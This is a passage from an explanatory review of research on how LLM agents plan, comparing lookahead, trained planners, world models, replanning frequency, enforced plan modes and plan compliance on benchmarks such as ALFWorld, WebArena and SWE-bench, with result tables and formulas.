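The accuracy column averages results across three question sets, four models and two existing agent frameworks. Lookahead more than halved the rate of falling into traps and quadrupled the rate of recovery. The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced every agent to begin with a correct link, and all of them failed when forced to begin with a trap. Planning could also make up for a smaller model. In one framework, LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE answered 73.9% of the questions in the CWQ set, compared with 68.6% for the much stronger GPT-4o with single-step choice.

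The trap figures probably come from a harder subset of the questions. On WebQSP, the single-step agent chose a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its errors. If those rates held for every question, its accuracy could not exceed about 51%, but its average accuracy on WebQSP was 78.2%. Traps are probably less common in ordinary questions than in the table.

Within both WebQSP and CWQ, accuracy fell rapidly as questions required more steps when the agent used single-step choice or beam search, and more slowly when it used lookahead. A comparison between the two sets does not show the same benefit. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links, while CWQ questions typically need two to four. Accuracy was about 18 points lower on CWQ than on WebQSP with both methods, at 59.8% versus 78.2% for single-step choice and 66.5% versus 84.7% for lookahead. However, CWQ questions may also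 be harder in ways unrelated to length.

Wang and colleagues also prove that single-step choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the agent scores action a above action b. The proof constructs a world in which a leads to nothing and b leads to a reward of M one step later. The agent chooses a and gets nothing, however large M is. Keeping more routes does not guarantee success, because a world can contain more attractive dead ends than the beam has places. Looking ahead has a limit too. For a task of H steps and an agent that counts only the rewards of the next k steps, there are worlds in which its loss is at least

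Rₘₐₓ · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward for any one step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-step task, an agent that looks two steps ahead can miss six such rewards, and one that looks nine steps ahead can miss two.

These are worst cases, and the world in the proof is chosen after the agent's scores are fixed. If the score for b already reflected the later reward, the single-step agent would choose b. A language model may well have learned that a river's source leads to a country and a country to its capital. The theorem therefore applies to agents that score actions without accounting for later rewards, and an agent can account for them while still choosing one action at a time.

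Wang and colleagues also tested 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which some actions make the goal impossible to reach. ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, and FLARE 77.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, reached 77.4% without explicit search. Training can apparently give an agent some of the foresight that FLARE gets by simulation.

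### Why the results are compatible

Both studies used questions from WebQSP and GrailQA, so the subject matter does not explain why they differ. But the agents retrieved facts differently. Otani and colleagues' agents wrote database queries, and one query can return everything that has a given relation to the starting point. If the agent got the relation's name slightly wrong, the tool looked for the closest match. The question largely determined the sequence of queries, and the worked examples showed what such a sequence looks like, so little that the agent found along the way would have changed a good plan. The researchers even removed HotpotQA questions in which an intermediate step might have several answers.

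The agents of Wang and colleagues had to choose among links without being able to tell from the question where each one led. A wrong turn also did more harm than a failed database query. It took the agents away from the answer, and the single-step agents rarely found their way back. A failed query changes nothing, and Otani and colleagues allowed up to eight retries.

The agents that looked ahead in the graph could preview what would happen because they had the true links and a way to score where those links led. The full-horizon agent of Otani and colleagues wrote one plan from the model's existing knowledge, without simulating that plan or comparing it with another.

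Planning further ahead can therefore mean writing down more steps or examining more consequences before choosing the next step. Otani and colleagues tested writing down more steps and found that it saves tokens when the first plan is usually right. FLARE examines up to three steps but carries out only one before planning again. An agent that books travel might need to do both. It can list its steps in advance because booking involves searching, comparing and paying, but it should examine the consequences before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

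### A separately trained planner

*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLET, a system that plans the outline of a task over a long horizon and its actions over a short one. A planner model reads the task and writes the outline. A second model, the executor, keeps the outline in its context and chooses one action at a time.

To train the planner, Si and colleagues first had a stronger model write plans based on recorded solutions. They tested each plan on two versions of the same executor, a novice and one already trained for the tasks, and discarded it if either version did worse with the plan than without it. They trained the planner on the remaining plans, then improved it by reinforcement learning. For each executor, a new plan earned a reward only if that executor completed more of the task with the plan than without it. They multiplied the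 reward by (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where α is a fixed positive number, n is the number of actions the executor took without the plan, and m is the number it took with the plan, so plans that saved more actions earned more.

The tests used ALFWorld, simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table compares average scores without a planner, with an earlier trained planner called MPO, and with EAGLET. GiGPO trains the executor itself by reinforcement learning.

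| Executor | No planner | MPO | EAGLET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GiGPO | 82.8 | 84.2 | 87.6 |

Stronger executors gained fewer points, partly because they had less room to improve. EAGLET closed 33% of the gap to a perfect score for the untrained Llama model, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for GPT-5. Even the executor already trained on the tasks gained almost five points from an outline.

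Some of this gain may come from knowledge of the test worlds. Si and colleagues trained the planner for the kinds of task on which they tested it, so an outline could contain information about how a particular simulation works as well as what GPT-5 should do first. The comparison shows that a trained planner helps, but not how much of the gain comes from planning ahead and how much from the extra training.

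### Predicting results with a world model

The lookahead agents in the graph could follow its true links, but most agents have no exact simulator of their surroundings. They can use a world model instead, which predicts what will happen after an action. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, built an agent that proposes up to eight actions at each step. A language model predicts the immediate result of each action, and an evaluator gives that result a cost C between 0 and 100, with lower costs for results that bring the goal closer. The agent then weights each action in proportion to

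exp(−C/λ)

where λ controls how strongly it favours low costs. With λ = 10, an action with a cost of 10 gets about 95% of the weight against one with a cost of 40. A final model sees the predictions and weights and chooses an action or writes a new one. The agent carries out that action and starts again. It also keeps a memory of what worked and where its predictions were wrong.

Lu and colleagues compared this agent with ReAct on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. The table gives success rates on a single attempt.

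| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, lookahead | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 20.1% | 65.7% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9% | 28.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 56.7% |

The agent also outperformed ITP-I, an earlier lookahead method, which succeeded on 32.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 36.7% of ScienceWorld tasks with the Gemma model. The ReAct scores on ALFWorld are low compared with the 61.3% that Wang and colleagues got from ReAct with the older GPT-4o-mini. The studies used different task selections and scaffolds, so success rates are comparable only within each study.

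Comparing several actions accounted for little of the gain. With one proposed action per step, the Gemma agent succeeded on 60.4% of ALFWorld tasks, seven tasks fewer than with eight proposals. Without its memory, it succeeded on 56.7%. Most of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps from reading a prediction before committing to an action or from making more model calls per step. The extra calls also slow the lookahead agent, which took 6.72 seconds per step compared with 0.51 for ReAct.

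An agent with access to a world model may still use it poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could choose when to run a simulation. Many tended not to run one even when it would have helped, and this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models. When they did run one, they often considered only one possible future or followed their own reasoning over the simulation's result. The scaffold of Lu and colleagues avoids the first problem by making a prediction at every step instead of leaving the choice to the model.

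### Longer and less certain work

Every task in these experiments has a definite goal, a known set of tools or actions and a way to check success. Most are also short. Two steps of lookahead cover much of a four-link question but very little of a job with hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues' bound implies that an agent looking two steps ahead in a 301-step task would, in the worst case, miss as many as 100 of the largest rewards. Real tasks are seldom that unfavorable, but success on four-link questions is weak evidence that short lookahead will work on tasks with hundreds of steps.

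Lookahead also depends on telling promising positions from poor ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores needed for this may be noisy, hard to obtain or unavailable outside their graphs. Half-finished research or software may score worse than an abandoned project until the last part is in place, and a planner that trusts the scores would then give up on the better option.

Otani and colleagues expect single-step planning to remain useful when an agent has to explore, although they did not test such tasks. Suppose a manager asks an agent why an online shop's sales have fallen. The agent cannot write all its database queries in advance, because after seeing the first result it may need to look into prices, advertising or a broken payment page. It may also find that sales have not fallen and the shop has been miscounting them.

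## Experiments on fixed plans, replanning and how often to replan

The comparison by Otani and colleagues leaves open how much replanning helps and how often an agent should do it. Three studies from 2026 tested these questions in simulated worlds, in software repair and on websites. People use "rigid" both for software that makes a model work through its plan in order and for a plan that the agent may not change, and the studies' results help to separate the two.

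### What a new plan gains and costs

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat replanning as a choice with a benefit and a cost. At step t the agent has a context cₜ and a current plan P, and it can either keep P or write a new plan P′. Let V(cₜ, P) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it acts on P from here. The planning advantage is the expected gain from switching:

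A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, P′) − V(cₜ, P)]

E is the average over the plans the model might write. The advantage is close to zero if the current plan still fits, and negative if the model tends to write a worse one. The advantage usually grows as the plan ages and jumps after a surprise. A general plan such as "find iron" lasts longer than a list of moves but gives less guidance.

Against this advantage stand three costs:

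C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The token cost, C_tokens = k_tokens · |P′|, is proportional to the length of the new plan. The latency cost is the harm from waiting while the model writes, which matters for a robot but is about zero in a game that pauses for each turn. The third cost is instability:

C_noise = k_noise · f · (1 − Q̄)

Here f is how often the agent replans, Q̄ is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise sets the scale. The agent should replan when A_plan is greater than C_plan.

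An agent that keeps switching between imperfect plans can do worse, even when replanning is instant and effortless. The earlier calculation for stale plans left out this instability cost, so it implied that an agent that could replan effortlessly would do so after every step. The instability cost disappears only when plans are perfect (Q̄ = 1).

The formulas are a way of thinking about the problem, and the agent does not calculate them as it runs. Paglieri and colleagues have no direct measure of C_noise, but they expect it to show up as lower reward and wasted movement.

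### Planning every k steps

To look for these effects, the researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, on two kinds of task without extra training. The first was Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures to unlock 22 achievements. The second was a graph-search task in which the agent moves through a network to reach a target but sees only the part near its position, so it runs into dead ends.

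The researchers told the model to write a plan every k steps, with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to act on its latest plan in between. Another version never wrote a plan. Each version played 100 games with different random seeds. Every version received each new observation before acting, so k controlled only how long the agent kept each plan.

In both tasks, performance peaked at an intermediate frequency. The Crafter scores were as follows.

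| Llama 3.3 70B | Score | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never plans | 0.343 | 560 |
| Plans every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Plans every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step took more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and scored lower. The agent that never planned still reached 90% of the best score with about 5% of the tokens.

In the graph task, the researchers counted how often an agent returned to where it had been two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, which fits the idea that it kept changing course, but the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. Keeping a plan for a few steps seems to steady an agent's movements, and replanning at every step removes that benefit.

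Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to common agents. Writing a plan gives the model space to reason, while the agent that never planned could output only an action, so some of the gain from occasional plans may come from reasoning of any kind. Paglieri and colleagues also count ReAct as planning at every step, but a ReAct thought can be a short remark that leaves the plan unchanged. The drop at k = 1 is therefore better evidence against writing a whole new plan before every action than against ReAct.

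The best frequency also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B did sharply worse the more it planned, both in Crafter and in a set of text games. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on the graph task as it planned more often, and did better with no plan or with a plan every 16 steps, which nearly always meant one plan at the start. In Crafter its score fell markedly when it planned at every step, partly because it mixed up the markers around a plan with those it had learned to put around its private reasoning. Paglieri and colleagues describe a peak at intermediate frequencies as a consistent trend, but for some of these pairings of model and task, little or no planning worked best.

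A newer model would probably write better plans, which would reduce the harm from instability, and it may also need fewer of them. The four-step interval at which performance peaked is therefore a poor default for current agents.

### Training a model to choose when to plan

An agent that replans at fixed intervals cannot replan in response to surprises. Paglieri and colleagues first asked models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan at every step or never. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages.

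For the first stage, the 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter and planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, depending on the game. One copy of the 8B model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions. A second copy learned from the same actions with the plans removed. In the second stage, each copy practised the game by reinforcement learning. The intended objective is to maximise the expected value of

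Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − dₜ · C_tokens)

where rₜ is the game's reward and dₜ is 1 if the agent writes a plan at step t and 0 if it does not. In early runs, penalties on planning often stopped the agents from planning altogether, so the researchers removed them and let the game's reward teach the right frequency.

| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
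| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

An agent that planned but saw no examples of planning before reinforcement learning wrote about 10,800 tokens per game and scored lower than one that wrote no plans. When agents saw examples first, planning raised the final score from 0.298 to 0.387.

The trained 8B agent also beat the untrained 70B model's best score of 0.379 by 0.008, using 85% fewer tokens. That gap is very small, and the comparison favours the small model, which had been trained on Crafter and on the large model's own games. The difference between the two 8B agents is stronger evidence that planning helps, because both had learned from the same recorded actions.

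Reinforcement learning made the agent keep its plans longer, from an average of 13 steps to 23, though the median rose only from 12 to 14. A judge model classified 20% of the trained agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as replaced for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 16% and 35%. The trained agent was also better at following plans that people wrote for it. With such plans it collected a diamond, which completes the game, after about 20 attempts, but it never did so on its own.

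When the researchers later restored the token penalties in a separate test, the agents planned less and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write out its plans because its weights already encode the planning. It is also possible that the written plans mainly helped the agents learn.

### What happens to a plan without enforcement

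The Crafter agents could drift from their plans at any time, because the plans were only text in the context. Oota and colleagues tested what changes when the scaffold controls the order of the work. They used three models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four sets of tasks: 134 household chores in ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks in Mind2Web, 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 204 tasks on the simulated websites of WebArena. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and normally allowed 24 actions per attempt.

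The agents used four planning modes. In Predefined mode the list of steps never changes, so an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop keeps that step even if no mug is there. In Sequential mode the agent may rewrite the remaining steps. Hierarchical mode uses the nested subgoals described earlier. Search mode uses competing plans, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

In one condition, the model chose a mode and wrote a plan, and an ordinary ReAct loop received that plan as text. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out, in the planned order, all the steps that the program could match. The table shows how often the agent did so, as a range across the three models.

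| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The abstract gives 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, but this range leaves out Gemma on SWE-bench, where 12.1% of plans survived. Some groups of long plans are also very small.

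Agents would follow fewer long plans to the end even if they were equally likely to follow every step. An agent that follows each step with probability 0.78 will follow all of a five-step plan 29% of the time and all of a nine-step plan 11% of the time. The Mind2Web results roughly fit this pattern. In ALFWorld, the rate falls faster as plans get longer, so the agents there probably did lose track of longer plans, or found good reasons to leave them.

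The check does not distinguish those two cases, and it is noisy. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories, they agreed only 71% of the time. After correcting for chance, the program's agreement with each judge was about as high as the judges' agreement with each other.

### Success when software enforces the plan

In the enforced condition, the scaffold passes the steps or subgoals to the model in the order the mode requires. Oota and colleagues ran every mode on every task, regardless of which mode the model would have chosen. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the best result in each row in bold.

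| Tasks and model | ReAct, no plan | ReAct, plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | **91.8** |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | **79.6** |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | **60.0** | 49.5 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | **5.8** | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
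| Mind2Web, Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | **5.2** |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | **14.7** | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | **44.2** | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | **33.0** | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | **29.0** | 21.1 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | **58.0** |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | **57.7** |
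| WebArena, Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | **37.8** | 30.6 |

Giving ReAct a plan as text made little difference, though on Mind2Web it lowered success for all three models. Enforcing the plan's structure often helped much more. In the headline results, DeepSeek's score rose from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld and from 36.0% to 44.2% on SWE-bench.

Those figures compare the plan as text with whichever mode scored best, which someone building an agent doesn't know in advance. A fairer comparison lets the model choose the mode in both conditions. DeepSeek then scored 72.1% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench with enforcement. Enforcement still scored higher in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and tasks, but by a smaller margin.

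The reason for the gain is not obvious, because the agents often succeeded without finishing their plans. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had almost 14 steps on average, and in a single-seed analysis the agent completed only two of them before it ran out of actions. It still fixed more bugs in this mode than in any other. Perhaps working on one subgoal at a time keeps the model from wandering, and the repair comes early. On ALFWorld, a judge model's score for the written plan had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.18). For DeepSeek and Qwen, Search had the lowest-rated plans but did best.

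### Extra attempts and extra computing

Search has an advantage in this comparison because it averages 3.35 attempts per task, while the other modes make one. Oota and colleagues therefore ran plain ReAct three times on each task and had the same judge pick one attempt. They also counted how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded, which is the success rate ReAct would have with a perfect judge.

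| Tasks and model | One ReAct run | Three runs, judge picks | Three runs, perfect judge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |

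Extra attempts alone do not explain DeepSeek's result with Search on ALFWorld. Even with a perfect judge, three ReAct attempts would have solved 60.0% of the chores, far below Search's 91.8%. Search tries distinct plans, while a ReAct agent that starts again may repeat its first idea. On SWE-bench, repeating ReAct did slightly better than Search, so the extra attempts can account for all of Search's gain there. The WebArena comparison is less exact because Search made nearly four attempts per task and ReAct made three.

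This control matches the number of attempts but not the total compute. Hierarchical and Search generally used more tokens and more model calls than the other modes. More tokens did not always bring more success. On ALFWorld, Search solved more tasks than Hierarchical with fewer tokens when the model was DeepSeek or Qwen. But Hierarchical, the best mode for repairing software, was not compared with a ReAct agent given the same token budget. With DeepSeek on SWE-bench, three ReAct runs and a judge reached 41.0%, which closes more than half of the gap between 36.0% and 44.2%. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from structure.

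### Models choose modes badly

Enforcing a plan matters less if the model picks an unsuitable kind of plan. In 11 of the 12 pairings, letting the model choose a mode for each task did worse than always using the mode that was best overall. The paper claims this for all 12, but its results show that Gemma scored 43.2% on WebArena with its own choices and 37.8% with the best single mode. The largest loss was DeepSeek's on ALFWorld, where it scored 72.1% with its own choices and 91.8% with Search alone.

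The choices seem to reflect habit. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each mode. In the ten pairings they tested, the real choices did no better than the shuffled ones beyond what chance would explain. Extra reasoning before the choice did not reliably help, and for DeepSeek on ALFWorld it lowered success from 72.1% to 65.6%. Eight worked examples of tasks and their best modes raised success there from 65.6% to 81.2%, but brought much smaller gains elsewhere.

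There may also be little to gain from choosing a mode for each task. DeepSeek solved 97.8% of the ALFWorld chores at least once in three runs of Search, compared with 95.3% in at least one of the four modes. Most of the apparent advantage of a perfect chooser over Search's 91.8% therefore comes from making more attempts, so a developer would do better to find the best mode for a given model and kind of task and keep it.

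### Replanning after failure on live websites

An agent that plans before seeing a website has to guess how the site works. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used 104 tasks on live websites to test whether one round of replanning can repair a plan based on bad guesses. Their agent writes a list of subgoals and tries to achieve each one by clicking, typing and following links. A judge model checks whether the subgoal is complete. If the agent still hasn't completed it after several tries, the agent decides whether to continue from its last success or start again, and writes a new plan.

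One task was to find the deals at Great Escape, a Six Flags theme park. The agent planned to pick the park from a menu on the company's site, but it tried three times and failed each time. The human plan went to the park's own page first. An agent that replans after the menu fails has a reason to try that route, which it didn't have when it made its first plan.

With GPT-5-nano, the study's main model, replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed, yet the new plans looked less like the human ones. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% before replanning to 56.1% afterwards. For plans in PDDL, a formal planning language that states what each action requires and changes, it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%.

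Aghzal and colleagues conclude that exploring a site makes plans easier to carry out, even if they resemble human plans less. Their instructions may also explain part of the drop in resemblance, because they require an agent that continues from its last success to list only the remaining steps. If this list is then compared with the full human plan, the steps the agent has already finished count as missing. The share of missing steps in PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, which is consistent with this explanation.

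How much of the higher success comes from the new plan is harder to determine, because replanning also gives the agent another attempt, and the study reports no results for an agent that simply retries its first plan. A second attempt can help by itself. In Oota and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek's best mode on SWE-bench solved 44.2% of the bugs in one run, but 50.3% in at least one of two runs.

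Better plans also have a limited effect when the model cannot carry them out. Given plans that people had checked and corrected, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, and about a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3% with the same plans and gained very little from replanning. GPT-5-nano was also used to judge the results, and its judgments matched people's on 43 of 50 final results.

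### Enforcing a plan and refusing to change it

Predefined and Sequential modes both make the agent work through a list, but only Sequential lets it change the list, so the difference between their scores is the best available estimate of the effect of revising a plan. The difference between the scores for Predefined mode and for ReAct with the plan as text is a rougher estimate of the effect of enforcing a plan, because ReAct received plans of all four kinds. The table shows both differences in percentage points.

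| Tasks and model | Gain from enforcing a fixed list | Further gain from allowing revision |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | +1.0 | +11.2 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | +36.2 | +3.5 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | +10.4 | −3.3 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | +1.2 | +2.3 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | +8.0 | −6.4 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | +12.1 | −7.7 |
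| WebArena, DeepSeek | −10.0 | +1.7 |
| WebArena, Qwen | +2.6 | −4.9 |
| WebArena, Gemma | −1.4 | +7.4 |

Enforcing the plan helped Gemma most. On ALFWorld, it solved 15.3% of the chores when it had its plan as text and 51.5% when the scaffold took it through the plan as a fixed list. A model that loses track of a task when left to choose each step can gain a lot from being led through its own plan. DeepSeek, the strongest ReAct agent on WebArena, lost 10 points there when the scaffold enforced its plan.

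Letting agents revise their plans raised scores by only about one point on average, with large gains in some cases and large losses in others. All three models gained on ALFWorld, where an agent has to find out where things are. A kitchen doesn't change while the agent works, unlike the world in which Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did badly, but a plan that sends the agent to an empty countertop fails just as an outdated one does.

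On SWE-bench, Qwen and Gemma did better when they could not revise their plans. The agents could not run tests there, so they received little evidence that a plan was wrong, and a weaker model may have replaced good steps with worse ones. In the terms of Paglieri and colleagues, replanning had a small planning advantage and a larger instability cost. DeepSeek gained at least slightly from revision on every set of tasks, which suggests that stronger models make better use of it. These figures may understate the harm of a fully rigid plan, because even in Predefined mode the agent could adapt the details of each step to what it saw.

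In hierarchical mode, the agent fixes an outline at the start and works out the details of each part when it reaches it. Of the three modes that make a single attempt, hierarchical mode was the best for every model on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena. It was the worst of these modes for every model on Mind2Web, where one wrong step fails the whole task. Hierarchical mode had more compute available, so its structure doesn't fully explain its lead on the other three benchmarks.

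An enforced outline does harm when one of its subgoals is impossible, as with the theme-park menu, because an agent that must finish that subgoal before moving on will spend its remaining actions on it. The design of Aghzal and colleagues addresses this by enforcing the order of the subgoals but letting the agent rewrite them after repeated failure. Measuring how much the rewriting helps would require running the same agent with the same number of attempts and actions, but making it keep its first outline.

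## Recorded runs: whether agents follow their plans

Most coding agents work from a plan in the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. Their scaffold puts the plan there but does not enforce it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, to find out how closely agents follow such a plan and whether following it helps.

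Oota and colleagues had checked whether agents carry out plans they write themselves. Liu and colleagues instead gave agents a plan written by people, the same one for every bug. They tried eight versions of it with four models: GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models; DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model; and Devstral-small, a smaller model built for coding. The main tests used the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A smaller test used SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that the models are less likely to have seen in training.

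### Measuring plan compliance

The standard plan has four phases. In navigation (N), the agent searches for the relevant code and reads it. In reproduction (R), it writes a new test that fails because of the bug. In the patch phase (P), it edits the code, and in validation (V), it runs tests to check the repair. A program assigns each action in a trajectory to one of these phases, or to another category such as running the tests that came with the code. This turns the trajectory into a string of letters.

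Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases in it, and S the set of phases that appear in the trajectory. Plan compliance has three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

phases present = |Φ ∩ S| / m

order kept = (largest number of planned phases that first appear in the planned order) / m

no extra phases = m / |Φ ∪ S|

The overall score is their geometric mean:

plan compliance = (phases present × order kept × no extra phases)^(1/3)

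A very low value in one part lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. An agent with values of 1, 1 and 0.125 scores 0.5, whereas the ordinary average is about 0.71.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent spends its first four steps writing and rewriting a test to reproduce the bug. It first reads the code at step 5, makes its first edit at step 8 and begins validation at step 10. The planned order is navigation, reproduction, patch, validation (N, R, P, V). Navigation comes too late, but the other three phases are in order, so order kept is 3/4. All four phases are present and there are no others, which makes the overall score 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91, even though the agent did not fix the bug.

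Skipping a phase lowers the score more than doing it at the wrong time, because a missing phase reduces both the score for phases present and the score for order kept. An agent that leaves out one phase scores about 0.83. Another agent in the paper went straight from reading the code to editing it, then submitted the result. It scored 0.5 for phases present, 0.5 for order kept and 0.63 overall. An agent that follows the whole plan but adds one extra kind of phase scores about 0.93.

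A high score shows that the agent's work followed the planned outline of phases, but these phases are too coarse to capture its strategy. An agent can read the wrong file, write a test unrelated to the bug, make a useless edit, pass its own test and still get a perfect score. The order part of the score also counts only the first time each phase appears, so an agent that goes through the four phases once and then takes fifty aimless steps loses no points, provided it adds no new kind of phase.

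### Compliance with the standard plan

The table gives the share of bugs each model fixed under the standard plan, and its average compliance on the bugs it fixed and the bugs it did not.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Compliance, fixed | Compliance, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

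Devstral-small almost always went through all four phases in order. It lost points because it also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not mention. GPT-5 mini often ran them too. Liu and colleagues consider this useful and take it as a sign that the standard plan is incomplete, so the metric counts some good practice as non-compliance.

The other three models tended to skip reproducing the bug, and the two DeepSeek models often wrote a test before looking through the code. GPT-5 mini often went straight from reading to editing when the bug was easy, but more often reproduced it first when it was hard.

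Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as the trajectory grows, because it competes with a growing history of files, commands and error messages. Their comparison of models does not show this pattern. Devstral-small had by far the longest and most tangled trajectories, averaging 179 moves from one action to the next, compared with 27 for DeepSeek-V3, yet it complied best. Across all the runs, compliance had only a very weak positive correlation with trajectory size (at most 0.2). The models' training differs too much for these results to rule out an effect of length within any one model.

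### Why compliance and success go together

Three of the four models complied slightly more on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. The differences are 0.02 to 0.04, and GPT-5 mini's goes the other way, probably because it adjusts to difficulty. On easy bugs, its average compliance was 0.75 when it succeeded and 0.81 when it failed, as one would expect if it took a shortcut on simple repairs and returned to the full procedure when a repair proved difficult. On hard bugs, it complied more when it succeeded (0.83) than when it failed (0.68). The models fix few hard bugs, so the 0.83 average probably comes from a small number of runs.

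Even a much stronger correlation would not show that following the plan causes success. A difficult bug can cause both failure and poor compliance, because an agent that cannot find the fault keeps alternating between reading and editing and never reaches validation. Failure can also lower the compliance score, since a run that breaks off early has no later phases on record.

Comparing models also shows no consistent link between compliance and success. Devstral-small leads on both, but DeepSeek-V3 complied more than GPT-5 mini and fixed far fewer bugs.

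Training makes the score even harder to interpret. Many coding models have been trained on bug repairs, so a model may navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, and score highly, even if the plan has no effect on what it does. To test for this, Liu and colleagues changed the plan and checked whether the agents' behaviour changed with it.

### Removing, adding and moving phases

The table summarises how each change affected the share of bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan.

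| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan at all | Small drop | Small drop | Substantial drop | Largest drop |
| Reproduction removed | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop | Very large drop |
| Validation removed | Large drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Slight drop | Lowest success of the four |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Little change | Little change | Clear drop | Very low success |
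| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change | Little change | Little change | Substantial drop |
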